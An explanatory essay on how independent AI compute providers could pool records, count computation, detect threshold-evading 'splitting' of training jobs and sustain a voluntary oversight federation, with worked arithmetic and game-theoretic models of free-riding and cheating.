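# How independent compute providers could coordinate joint oversight without central management

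## What could compute providers oversee together that none can see alone?

Compute providers are organisations that own or operate large numbers of AI chips and let others use them. Developers need these chips to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data, and to answer users' requests with the finished model, which is called inference. The largest AI systems take tens of thousands of chips or more, and most developers rent them. A provider therefore knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how many weeks, while governments and outside researchers mostly have to guess.

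Researchers have proposed that providers use this knowledge to watch for AI work that breaks rules or poses serious risks. Under joint oversight, several providers would share the monitoring and reporting of who uses large amounts of compute and for what kind of work. They could do this as a federation, a standing arrangement in which members keep their own owners, budgets and staff but follow agreed common rules. A federation takes resources to set up and more to keep running, so it is worth having only if each provider would miss something that matters by watching only its own data centres.

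### Who owns the machines

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Google owned about a quarter of them. Nobody publishes a full inventory, so these figures are based on sales data, company accounts and analysts' estimates.

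The industry calls the five "hyperscalers", but their businesses differ. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest clouds, and Oracle also mainly rents out its chips. Meta has no cloud division and uses its chips itself.

The specialised AI clouds, or neoclouds, come below them and are younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Epoch AI names CoreWeave as the largest, with 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, lists Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the other major ones, and says there are "at least dozens more". SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* (2025), a ranking of clouds that rent out AI chips, tracked 209 providers in November 2025, up from 124 in October 2024. A federation with a handful of members could therefore cover most of the world's AI chips but still leave out well over a hundred small firms.

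Public supercomputing centres, such as the US national laboratories, run large clusters for scientific simulation and, increasingly, AI research. Governments also support what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI" projects, which made up around 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them.

Lastly, some AI developers have their own data centres. Google and Meta have AI laboratories within the parent company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that xAI owned most of the compute it used before SpaceX acquired the company, and that SpaceX now rents part of that capacity to others, including Anthropic and Google. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the compute they use.

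These categories overlap. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, and Meta, which owns millions of H100-equivalents, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. In such arrangements, the company that runs the machines knows its tenant but only the tenant knows the actual user, so identifying who is using a given chip can require both companies' records.

### What one provider can see

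*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that a compute provider could play between AI developers and governments. As a securer, it protects the models and data on its premises from theft. As a record keeper, it keeps high-level information about how much compute each customer used. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether their work matches their description of it. As an enforcer, it limits or cuts off access for customers who break the rules.

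The same paper rates some of these roles as more feasible than others. Keeping records and closing accounts are highly feasible, since providers already do both. Current security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A provider that cannot look at code or data can block a customer but not a particular model. Security is largely a matter for each site, but the other roles depend on information that several providers could combine.

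Compute providers hold a perhaps surprising amount of information, given that they do not normally read their customers' code. Heim and colleagues reviewed the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

| What the provider can record | What it helps to establish | Can the customer distort it? |
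|---|---|---|
| Names, billing addresses, payment details, internet addresses, times of access | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
| Number and type of chips rented, hours of use | Size of the job | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Size and kind of job | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips and their memory | Size and kind of job, in finer detail | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
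| Code, training data, model settings | What exactly the customer is doing | Providers do not normally collect it |

Billing data is probably the most useful entry here, because a customer who gives a false name still has to rent the chips it trains on. Power use and network traffic add a rough idea of the kind of work. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review written for power engineers, describes training as thousands of chips running at or near full power for days or months, occasionally dropping towards idle and recovering within seconds. Power use during inference fluctuates irregularly. A training run also exchanges little data with the outside internet, whereas a model that serves users exchanges data with them constantly.

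Two providers can add up a customer's use only if both have worked out that it is the same customer, which makes identity the weak point in combining their records. Know-your-customer checks, which verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do, therefore matter more when records come from several providers. For the few customers who rent at the largest scale, Heim and colleagues suggest a more demanding check, something like the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning a report on who ultimately owns the company.

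### Counting computation

Some rules for AI apply above a compute threshold, an amount of computation that triggers a duty such as reporting. To know whether a customer has reached one, a provider needs an estimate of how many arithmetic operations the customer's chips performed. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. In its simplest form it is a single multiplication:

**operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time**

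Peak speed is the most operations per second a chip can perform. Utilisation is the share of that peak it reaches in practice. This is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

Take a threshold of 10^26 operations, the reporting line in a US executive order of 2023 that the government has since revoked. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion (9.89 × 10^14) operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Assume 34% utilisation and a run of 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

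9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations per chip

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 38,000 chips. A customer with that many H100s for three months could have reached the threshold.

A provider knows some of these inputs better than others. The invoice lists chips and hours, but the provider has to assume a utilisation rate unless it reads the activity counters inside the chips. If utilisation is 50% rather than 34%, 26,000 chips are enough to reach the threshold. The precision of the numbers the chip works with makes a larger difference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second with shorter, 8-bit numbers. At that speed and 34% utilisation, 19,000 chips reach the threshold. Two honest providers with the same customer on the same hardware could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of two or more.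 Providers have to agree on how to calculate their totals before they can usefully add them together.

The total is also only an upper limit on the size of any single job. A customer with 38,000 chips may have trained one large model, forty small ones, or none. Heim and colleagues therefore treat the estimate as a way to find the few customers to examine more closely. They recommend that providers record the rate of computation as well as the running total, since a high rate shows early that a customer is heading for a threshold.

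### Where each provider's records stop

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s from one provider and 20,000 from another for the same 90 days. Each provider correctly calculates 5.2 × 10^25 operations, about half the threshold. The customer's actual total is 1.05 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, but neither provider can calculate it from its own data alone.

A customer could divide work among several compute providers so that none of them sees the whole, which is called splitting. Heim and colleagues compare it to structuring, a problem banks have dealt with for decades, in which a client breaks a large cash payment into several small ones to avoid an automatic report. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, judge that splitting is technically possible and that detecting it will be challenging unless cloud providers share information. They are unsure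 how likely anyone is to try it.

The tools one provider needs to oversee its own compute already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty proposed mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware and rates billing records as deployable now, along with automatic workload classification where customers cooperate. But each provider's records cover only that provider, and Ansari identifies the lack of any total across providers as their main limitation.

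Enforcement has the same gap. A provider that turns a customer away after a know-your-customer check protects only its own machines. The customer can apply to the next company on SemiAnalysis's list of 209, which won't know about the refusal. A shared warning may be the simplest thing joint oversight could add, because it needs no arithmetic and no agreement about utilisation. It does need a common standard for what justifies a refusal, or a customer whom one provider dropped over an unpaid bill might look dangerous to all the others.

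A combined total can also flag customers who have done nothing wrong. The customer with 20,000 chips in each of two places may be using all 40,000 to answer users' questions. On Epoch AI's reading of the reported figures, OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, so about half of the compute used by one of the world's largest customers did not go toward creating new models. If a rule concerns training, providers need to know what the chips are used for as well as how many there are.

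### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means trying to tell from the outside what type of computing job, or workload, is running on a provider's machines. The usual method is to collect measurements from jobs of known type and train a statistical classifier on them. In 2022 researchers did this with records of more than 3,000 jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reached 95% accuracy in distinguishing AI workloads across ten kinds of model. Heim and colleagues cite this result but caution that the jobs were more uniform than real customers' jobs would be and ran on only a few hardware set-ups, and that a 5% error rate might be far too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

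Results have improved since. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine readings per second that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these readings reveals code or data. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the electric current of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe, without relying on the chip's own readings. They told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, on AI models that were not in the classifier's training data.

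There is less evidence for whole data centres. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) develops a method for detecting a training run from a site's total power draw, but tests it on simulated data because real measurements were unavailable. Providers have such measurements. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool labelled examples to build better classifiers, which would help even if they never named their customers to each other.

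Even a classifier with accuracy in the high nineties can be wrong about most of the workloads it flags, because the cases of interest are rare. Suppose a group of providers runs 10,000 workloads, and 100 of them are training runs that a rule covers. A classifier that is right 95% of the time on both covered and uncovered workloads correctly flags 95 of the 100. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 workloads, so only about 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

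With the 2026 classifier, the same 10,000 workloads give about 99 correct flags and 303 false ones. Roughly a quarter of the flags are right, which is better, but the other three quarters would still lead to investigations that disturb customers needlessly. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97% of their classifier's flags were correct, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were training, so a flag was much more likely to be right. When only one job in a hundred is the kind being sought, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1% before even half the flags are right. This calculation has only recently become possible with real numbers. In April 2026 Ansari found no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power draw. Rahman and Tajdari published a rate in June, for a set of readings that includes power.

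Providers could reduce false alarms by looking only at large jobs, as Heim and colleagues recommend, because nearly all cloud workloads are far too small to matter. Suppose a size filter removes 9,800 of the 10,000 workloads, and the remaining 200 include all 100 that matter. If the classifier's error rates are the same for large jobs as for small ones, which nobody has shown, it would then raise only about 3 false alarms alongside 99 correct flags.

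Splitting undoes this remedy, because a provider can filter only by the size it sees, and a customer who uses several providers looks smaller to each of them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, allow for this by setting the filter at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold. By the arithmetic above, this corresponds to about 380 H100s for 90 days. Many ordinary companies rent that much, so the lower filter brings back many of the false alarms. Providers who could see a customer's combined total would face this trade-off less sharply, if at all. They could ignore a company with 400 chips at one cloud and none elsewhere, and look more closely at one whose moderate accounts add up to a large total.

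Joint classification would be complicated by the fact that a classifier outputs a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set the threshold low to avoid missing anything, and a provider to set it high to avoid bothering paying customers. Providers would presumably also differ from one another. A flag from a cautious member would then mean something different from a flag from a relaxed one, and the combined record would be only as reliable as its least careful contributor. They also point out that any scheme to detect splitting relies on each host's ability to classify the work on its own chips.

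### Are there enough large providers for splitting to matter?

A serious objection is that training at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day, is so expensive that very few companies can host it. Seferis and Fist put the number below ten. If so, a customer could divide a job among only a few hosts, and each part would probably be large enough for its host to notice without help. The hosts could also simply talk to one another. Seferis and Fist see the small number as an advantage because it makes information easy to exchange, and they suggest that providers might be willing to share key facts before any authority exists to require it.

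Today's market only partly supports the objection. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. Everyone else owns the other 29%, close to 6 million H100-equivalents, which is about 150 times the 38,000 chips in the worked example. Much of that capacity is busy, some belongs to Chinese companies, and a good deal is in clusters too small to be useful. But CoreWeave's 850 megawatts alone would amount to some 760,000 H100-equivalents if its chips compute as much per megawatt as OpenAI's did at the end of 2025. At the same ratio, 20,000 H100-equivalents need only about 22 megawatts. Surely well over ten companies can offer this much, though most of the 209 must be far too small.

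The objection is strong if the rule's threshold rises to cover only the very largest runs, but it weakens every year for runs just above a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations. On the assumptions used above, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 45 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. "Fewer than ten" is plausible for a run that takes a large part of such a fleet. But the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and each year of such growth puts a run of 10^26 operations within reach of more providers.

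It also treats using several providers as something only an evader would do, but the biggest customers do it openly because no single supplier can give them enough compute. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and has signed with Google and Amazon as well. Anthropic relies mainly on Amazon and Google, added CoreWeave in April 2026, and then agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents. No provider can see the total for either company. Even with OpenAI's disclosure of its power capacity, Epoch AI can only estimate that OpenAI had between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI's suppliers could calculate the total by adding up their invoices.

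The largest customers routinely spread their usage across four or five providers, which seems a better argument for joint oversight than the threat of evasion. Nobody has documented how often customers split work to stay under a threshold, and it may be rare. A federation also could not treat the use of several clouds as suspicious in itself, because it would then flag the industry's largest customers.

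Concentration causes a different problem, which pooling does not solve. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, so the other half, around an eighth of the world's total, serves Google itself. Meta owns roughly another tenth and rents none of it out. On these figures, more than a fifth of all AI compute has no outside customer for a provider to check. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage internal. They also warn that a provider and a developer have unusually strong reasons to report falsely when they are the same firm or close partners. Other members of a federation could ask such a company for its figures, but they would have no records of their own to check those figures against.

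### What "without central management" rules out

Providers could combine what they know in several ways, which differ in how much authority they place above the members. Central management here means a body with its own budget and the power to instruct members.

The loosest arrangement is pairwise notices, in which one provider tells another that it has closed an account or that a customer they share has grown unusually large. These notices need only a contact at each company and suit urgent warnings among a few firms that know each other. They work badly for adding up a customer's total computing power across providers. In the example of a customer with 20,000 chips at each of two providers, neither provider knows that the other serves the same customer, so each would have to ask every other provider. Five providers form 10 pairs, ten form 45, and all 209 of the clouds that SemiAnalysis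 tracks would form 21,736.

Common rules remove part of the difficulty. Members agree on who counts as the same customer, which precision and utilisation to assume, what confidence level a classifier must reach before it raises a flag, and what total triggers a notice to all members. Each member still does its own monitoring with its own staff and money. Heim and colleagues regard standard reporting across providers as crucial for cross-checks to work at all. Common rules alone would considerably narrow most of the gaps described so far.

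The rules need a secretariat, a small office that keeps the member list and the current text, calls meetings and files what members send in, but cannot give anyone orders. This limit on its power becomes less clear if the secretariat also collects and totals every member's customer records, because its staff would then know more about the AI industry than any member does. Influence of that kind tends to grow whether or not the founding document provides for it. One way to keep the office's role small is to use cryptographic methods that produce a joint total without a joint database.

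The most centralised option is an agency with its own money and legal powers, which can demand records, inspect data centres or order a provider to stop a job. Heim and colleagues favour something like this for the United States, inside the Department of Commerce. Seferis and Fist would have providers report large jobs either to one another or to a central regulator.

"Without central management" includes arrangements up to and including the secretariat, but not the agency. A government can still require every provider to keep certain records, as long as it doesn't run the arrangement through which providers compare them. In doubtful cases, the test is what happens when a member refuses to hand over a figure. An agency can compel the member to provide it, whereas a secretariat can only record the refusal and tell the other members, who each decide whether to keep sharing with that company.

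## Why would a provider join, and why might it leave the work to others?

A federation with no central manager cannot force providers to join, so each one has to decide whether membership is worth the money. A provider that supports joint oversight may still stay out, because it can get much of the benefit while its competitors do the monitoring. Economists call this free-riding and have a fairly well-developed theory of when it ruins a voluntary arrangement.

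### What membership costs and what it brings

Compute accounting is cheap because it relies mainly on billing records that providers already keep. Other work costs more because it needs staff to find out who owns a new customer, investigate the flags that a classifier raises (most of them false, at the error rates in the previous section) and write up the results in a form that other members can use. Customers who have to wait for these checks may also sign with a rival that does fewer of them.

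Sharing the records could also help a provider's competitors, because a table of who rents how many chips would show them its best customers. Providers may also worry that exchanging such data breaks antitrust law. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the US government to publish guidance on what they may exchange. Heim and colleagues add that oversight could affect US providers' sales abroad, including sales to foreign governments. They still expect only a limited effect on competition, because the measures would target customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. This keeps the number of checks small, but the contracts affected are also the ones a provider least wants to lose.

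Providers that don't join the scheme would still get some of its benefits. If monitoring stops someone from training a model to attack power grids, every provider is better off, including those that monitored nobody. Similarly, a legislature that decides not to regulate cloud companies because of voluntary oversight will probably leave non-members alone too. Members can advertise their membership to improve their reputations, but a scandal at one provider may damage trust in all of them. Warnings about particular customers are the clearest example of a benefit that members could keep to themselves.

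### Public goods, club goods and weak links

Fewer AI disasters are a public good because the providers that pay for monitoring cannot stop others from benefiting, and one provider's benefit does not reduce another's. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that large groups usually fail to supply such goods, even when every member would gain, because each member benefits whether or not it contributes. In his view, small groups do better, while a large group needs either coercion or a separate reward that only contributors receive. A federation without central management has little means of coercion.

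The separate reward could be a club good, which is something a group can share among its members and withhold from everyone else, such as a private swimming pool. The economist James Buchanan introduced the idea in 1965. A list of customers whom members have turned away fits the description well, because it is as useful to the tenth reader as to the first and the members choose who reads it.

The harm from free-riding also depends on how contributions combine. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) described two other possibilities, in which the result depends only on the smallest contribution or only on the largest. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the distinction to computer security and explains it with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the total work that goes into its wall,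 on the height of the wall at its lowest point or, if there are several walls, on the height of the highest one.

Turning away dangerous customers is mostly a weakest-link task, because a customer needs only one provider with lax checks and enough chips. The same is true of protecting a model from theft if its developer keeps copies with several providers. Compute accounting is closer to total effort, since each provider that contributes records makes the count more complete. It is also partly a weak-link task, because one provider that keeps no records can leave a large part of a customer's compute uncounted. Building a good workload classifier is a best-shot task, because one provider can build it and give the others a copy.

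In Varian's model, when the result depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and everyone else free-rides. When the result depends on the weakest link, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for all, because nobody benefits from doing more than the member who does least. Adding members therefore helps with total-effort tasks but can harm weakest-link ones, since a larger group is more likely to include a member with high costs. But a member of a weakest-link group knows that its own slacking will hurt it. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free-riding in weakest-link tasks and the most in best-shot tasks, where only the highest effort counts, and their laboratory experiments strongly confirmed this.

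### Ten providers and a coalition of four

Total effort is the standard case, and a small example shows how it goes wrong. Suppose there are ten equal-sized providers. Each provider that monitors spends $3 million a year and gives every provider, itself included, a benefit worth $1 million a year. These figures are only illustrative.

Suppose ten providers can each monitor at a cost of 3, and each one that does so brings a benefit of 1 to every provider, itself included. A provider that monitors alone loses 2. If all ten monitor, each receives 10, pays 3 and gains 7. But a provider that stops saves 3 and gives up only 1, so it is 2 better off whatever the other nine do. If all ten reason this way, nobody monitors and each misses the gain of 7.

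Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, analysed this kind of game to find out which treaties can survive without a world government. Each player first chooses whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, and each outsider does what is best for itself. The agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

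| Providers that monitor | Gain to each of them | Gain to each of the others | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 28 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 35 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 63 |
| 10 | 7 | – | 70 |

Three members only break even, so they stop monitoring. Four members gain 1 each, and none of them leaves, because the remaining three would stop and the one that left would get nothing. A fifth member gains 2 by monitoring but would gain 4 by leaving, because the other four still profit and would carry on. Members of any larger group also gain more by leaving, so the only stable coalition has four members. The total gain is then 28 out of a possible 70, and 24 of that goes to the six providers that do nothing.

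The exact number depends on whether members contribute when they break even. *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2016) and *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* (Burger and Kolstad, 2009) assume that they do, which would make the number three. Burger and Kolstad call their assumption arbitrary. Under either assumption, fewer than half of the providers do all the work.

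An agreement that takes effect only if all ten providers sign depends on each believing that the others would abandon the plan without it. Each would then have to choose between 7 and nothing, and would presumably sign. But if one held out, the other nine could still gain 6 each by going ahead, so their threat to abandon the plan is not believable. Barrett counts a threat only if the group would want to carry it out. The coalition of four passes this test because, if one member left, the remaining three would have nothing to gain by continuing.

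Barrett also finds that voluntary coalitions are largest when cooperation is worth least. If monitoring cost 8 instead of 3, a coalition would need nine members to profit, so nine would stay in. But cooperation by all ten would be worth only 20 in total, instead of 70.

Laboratory tests give this theory mixed support. Burger and Kolstad let participants form coalitions and found that coalitions grew when the benefits were higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts. McEvoy and Stranlund found that people resent free riders, which the basic model leaves out. The bigger the gap between members' and non-members' earnings, the less often their participants formed profitable coalitions. In the example, the fourth provider would gain 1 while six non-members gain 4 each, and some companies might refuse to join out of resentment. The figure of four is therefore more useful as a warning about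 incentives than as a forecast of how many providers would join.

Asking less of members may not persuade more providers to join. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that coalitions with lower requirements did not attract more members. Results improved substantially when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all. The way a federation sets its rules may therefore matter as much as how demanding they are.

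### When benefits for members are large enough

Now add a club benefit, B, which a provider receives only if it belongs to the federation and monitors. With all ten inside, each gets 7 + B. A provider that leaves gets 9, because the other nine keep monitoring. Full membership is stable if

**7 + B ≥ 9, so B must be at least 2**

This equals what a provider saves by free-riding. At B = 2 the provider is indifferent, so in practice the benefit would have to be somewhat larger.

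A smaller benefit can leave the coalition smaller than no benefit would. If B is 1, monitoring effectively costs a member 2 instead of 3, and three members are enough to make a profit. The fourth can then leave without the others stopping, so the stable coalition shrinks from four to three. This follows from the same logic as Barrett's result about large coalitions. It may not hold for real companies, given what Burger and Kolstad observed, but it is a reason not to rely on small benefits.

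Whether shared warnings are worth 2 depends partly on how many providers share them. Suppose each member's warnings are worth 0.25 to every other member. In a group of four, a member receives 0.75 in warnings, which is too little to attract a fifth. In a group of ten, it receives 2.25, which is enough to keep everyone in. A group of eight would still lose members, because each gets 6.75 inside and could get 7 by leaving. The federation therefore could not grow one provider at a time and would have to start with nine or ten. A rule that the agreement takes effect only after nine signatures would help, because each provider would know it won't have to contribute to a group too small to be worth joining. Barrett thinks minimum-participation clauses serve this coordinating purpose in most treaties.

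Withholding warnings from non-members can defeat the purpose of the federation, though. If a member turns away a customer who seems to be building a cyberweapon, the customer may then apply to a non-member that hasn't been warned. It might make more sense to send urgent safety warnings to every provider and reserve mainly commercial ones for members, such as reports of stolen payment cards or unpaid bills. Members could also share classifiers and staff training. Sending urgent warnings to everyone would protect the public better, but it would give providers less reason to join the federation or stay in it.

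A penalty on outsiders has the same effect as a reward for members. Barrett credits the success of the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, partly to its restrictions on members' trade with non-members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter free riders. Compute providers also trade with one another. Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from smaller AI clouds. If the law allowed it, large members could rent only from providers that monitor, and losing that business might well cost a small cloud more than monitoring would.

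### Customers who go elsewhere

The calculation so far assumes that monitoring doesn't drive customers away. Suppose each member loses customers worth 1 to providers outside the group of ten, perhaps in another country, and would win them back if it stopped monitoring. A member of the full federation then gets 6 + B, while a provider that leaves still gets 9. The club benefit needed for full membership rises from 2 to 3.

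The club benefit needed to keep a provider in rises much further if dissatisfied customers have only one place to go. Suppose the world's ten large providers all belong to the federation and one drops out. If each of the other nine loses customers worth 1 to it, the dropout gains 9 on top of its free ride, and only a club benefit of 11 would have kept it in. This case is extreme, since one provider would rarely have room for all those customers. But being the only lax provider is worth more than being one of many, so the last few members may be the hardest to keep in a federation that covers almost everyone.

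When customers leave, members also lose sight of the activity they wanted to monitor. If half of the risky work moves out of sight, the benefit from each monitoring provider may fall from 1 to 0.5. Ten members would then gain 2 each instead of 7, and full membership would need a club benefit of 2.5, or 3.5 counting the lost customers. Heim and colleagues say the success of their own proposal depends on several countries adopting it, because AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Egan and Heim similarly say that US clouds would lose market share under a blanket US ban on renting chips to Chinese customers, while those customers developed their own capacity or found access elsewhere.

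It is hard to say how many customers would move, but the number surely depends on spare capacity. While chips are scarce, a provider that lost a large AI developer could probably rent the same chips to another. A customer with a run near the 10^26 threshold also can't move to most small clouds. If chips became plentiful, providers would compete harder for customers and each lost contract would hurt more, so a federation that looked stable during the shortage might come under strain.

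### How quickly members must catch a cheat

A provider can also join, receive the warnings and quietly stop monitoring. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, distinguishes this failure to comply from the failure to join, and notes that most models deal with only one. Compliance is easier to sustain when the same providers deal with each other repeatedly, because a provider that cheats then risks losing future benefits.

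To see how much easier, return to the ten providers without any club benefit and let them play the game repeatedly. All ten monitor until they detect that one has stopped, and then cooperation collapses for good. The discount factor, δ, is the present value of receiving 1 in the next period, so a δ of 0.9 means that 1 next period is worth 0.9 now. An honest member gets 7 in every period. A cheat gets 9 for the k periods before the others notice and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

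**7 / (1 − δ) ≥ 9 × (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ)**

which simplifies to

**δ^k ≥ 2/9**

δ has to be at least 0.22 if the others notice after one period, 0.69 if they need four periods, and 0.88 if they need twelve. If each period lasts three months, a four-period delay corresponds to finding out once a year. Losing customers worth 1 makes honesty less attractive, so the right-hand side becomes 3/9 and a four-period delay requires a δ of 0.76.

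How easily providers can meet these requirements depends on δ, which has to reflect both the interest rate and the chance that the arrangement will not last. At an interest rate of 10% a year, δ is about 0.98 for a three-month period, and on interest alone the providers could tolerate a delay of more than fifteen years. If there is also an even chance each year that a new law, a merger or a change in technology will end the arrangement, a benefit of 1 next year is worth only about 0.45 today, and the longest tolerable delay falls to just under two years. In an industry growing so quickly, companies may well doubt that any agreement will look the same in five years.

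The same mathematics applies to cartels, whose members must also catch cheats without going to court. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) show that two firms keeping prices high need a δ of at least (1/2)^(1/T) if a cheat can undercut for T periods before the other responds. They add that detailed data may help little if it arrives late, and that a cheat is easier to identify from individual firms' figures than from industry totals. A joint total would better protect compute providers' business secrets, but it would not show which member had stopped monitoring.

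Cheating is also hard to tell apart from good luck. A provider that reports no suspicious customers may have none, or it may not have checked. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a firm that loses sales cannot tell whether demand fell or a rival undercut it. The best response is a price war just long enough to deter cheating, because some price wars will punish an innocent firm. In the ten-provider example, a cheat gains 2 per period and a pause in cooperation costs it 7 per period. Ignoring discounting, the pause must last at least two-sevenths as long as the cheating did, or about three and a half months for a year of undetected cheating. The pause can be shorter if members detect cheating sooner. Members could also send each other test applications from fictitious risky customers to see whether anyone checks them.

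Punishing one provider by stopping everyone's monitoring has a deeper problem. After a collapse, all ten would be better off if they forgave the cheat and started again, since each would get 7 instead of nothing. A provider that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cheating. Barrett therefore considers a milder rule, under which the cheat must monitor for a period while the other nine stop. The nine would each get 1 during that period, but 7 if they forgave the cheat at once. In a group of n members, they would get 1 by punishing and n − 3 by forgiving, so they would be willing to carry out the punishment only if there were four members or fewer. Barrett's other model, which is quite different, gives the same limit.

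Cartels usually become harder to sustain as they add members because each member has a smaller share to protect. In the monitoring game, each member of a larger group has more to lose from a collapse, but the group also has a stronger reason to avoid one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the general difficulty that contributors cannot punish free riders by withdrawing their own contributions without harming themselves.

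Expelling a cheat is more believable, because the others can keep monitoring. The cheat then loses only the club benefit and continues to enjoy fewer disasters. Honesty pays in this case if

**δ^k ≥ 2/B**

A club benefit of exactly 2 was enough to keep providers from openly leaving, but it would now deter cheating only if the others noticed it at once. If B is 4 and discovery takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.84. If the arrangement has an even chance of ending each year, as assumed earlier, members would have to discover cheating within about ten and a half months, instead of nearly two years. A federation that relies on expulsion therefore needs a larger club benefit and faster checks than one that threatens total collapse, but its members might actually carry out their threat.

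### Very large and very small providers

Real providers are far from equal. Suppose one of the ten has four times as much at stake as the others, so that monitoring brings it a benefit of 4 at a cost of 3. It will monitor even if nobody else does. Olson expected this in groups with one dominant member, and thought it would often lead the small members to exploit the large one. Google, with about a quarter of the world's AI compute, might be in this position. Monitoring would also cost it more, but probably not in proportion to its size, since a company needs to write the software and agree on the legal terms only once.

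A very large provider that monitors its own machines does little to change the incentives of the other nine, each of which still pays 3 for a benefit of 1. It also can't check customers who never apply to it. But it can easily supply the best-shot part of the work, such as a classifier that it gives away to smaller companies.

Small providers matter most for weakest-link tasks. Suppose each provider gets 10 if all ten check their customers properly, and nothing if even one does not. If all ten check, each gains 7 after spending 3 on the checks, as before. A provider that then stops checking loses the whole 7, so it has no reason to free-ride. But a provider loses 3 if it starts checking and another doesn't, so each has to trust the others to check. A clear common standard is therefore valuable even without any penalty, since members mainly need to know what the others will do.

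Trust is not enough if one provider has too little to gain. A new cloud company with few assets and an uncertain future might value the result at 2 instead of 10, so it would refuse to spend 3 on checks. Caparros and Finus (2016) describe work that treats the least interested participant in such a task as the bottleneck, because all the others match its low effort. In the example, nine providers would lose 63 in total because the tenth values the result at 1 less than its checks cost. They could cover the difference without a common fund, for instance by lending the small company software or doing its most difficult checks.

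Small companies may also be the most tempted to break an agreement to win customers. In the cartel model of Ivaldi and colleagues, two equal firms need a δ of at least 0.5 to keep their agreement, but a firm with only 10% of the market needs a δ of at least 0.9, because it gives up little by ending the agreement and could win most of the market. The comparison is limited because a small cloud could not come close to serving most of the market for AI compute, but a single large customer might still double its revenue.

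### What the model leaves out

Finus lists the usual assumptions behind the simplest models of this kind: there is a single agreement that anyone may join, everyone decides once and at the same time, and nobody considers how others will react later. Providers, by contrast, could form several small federations, refuse unsuitable applicants and watch what their rivals do before deciding.

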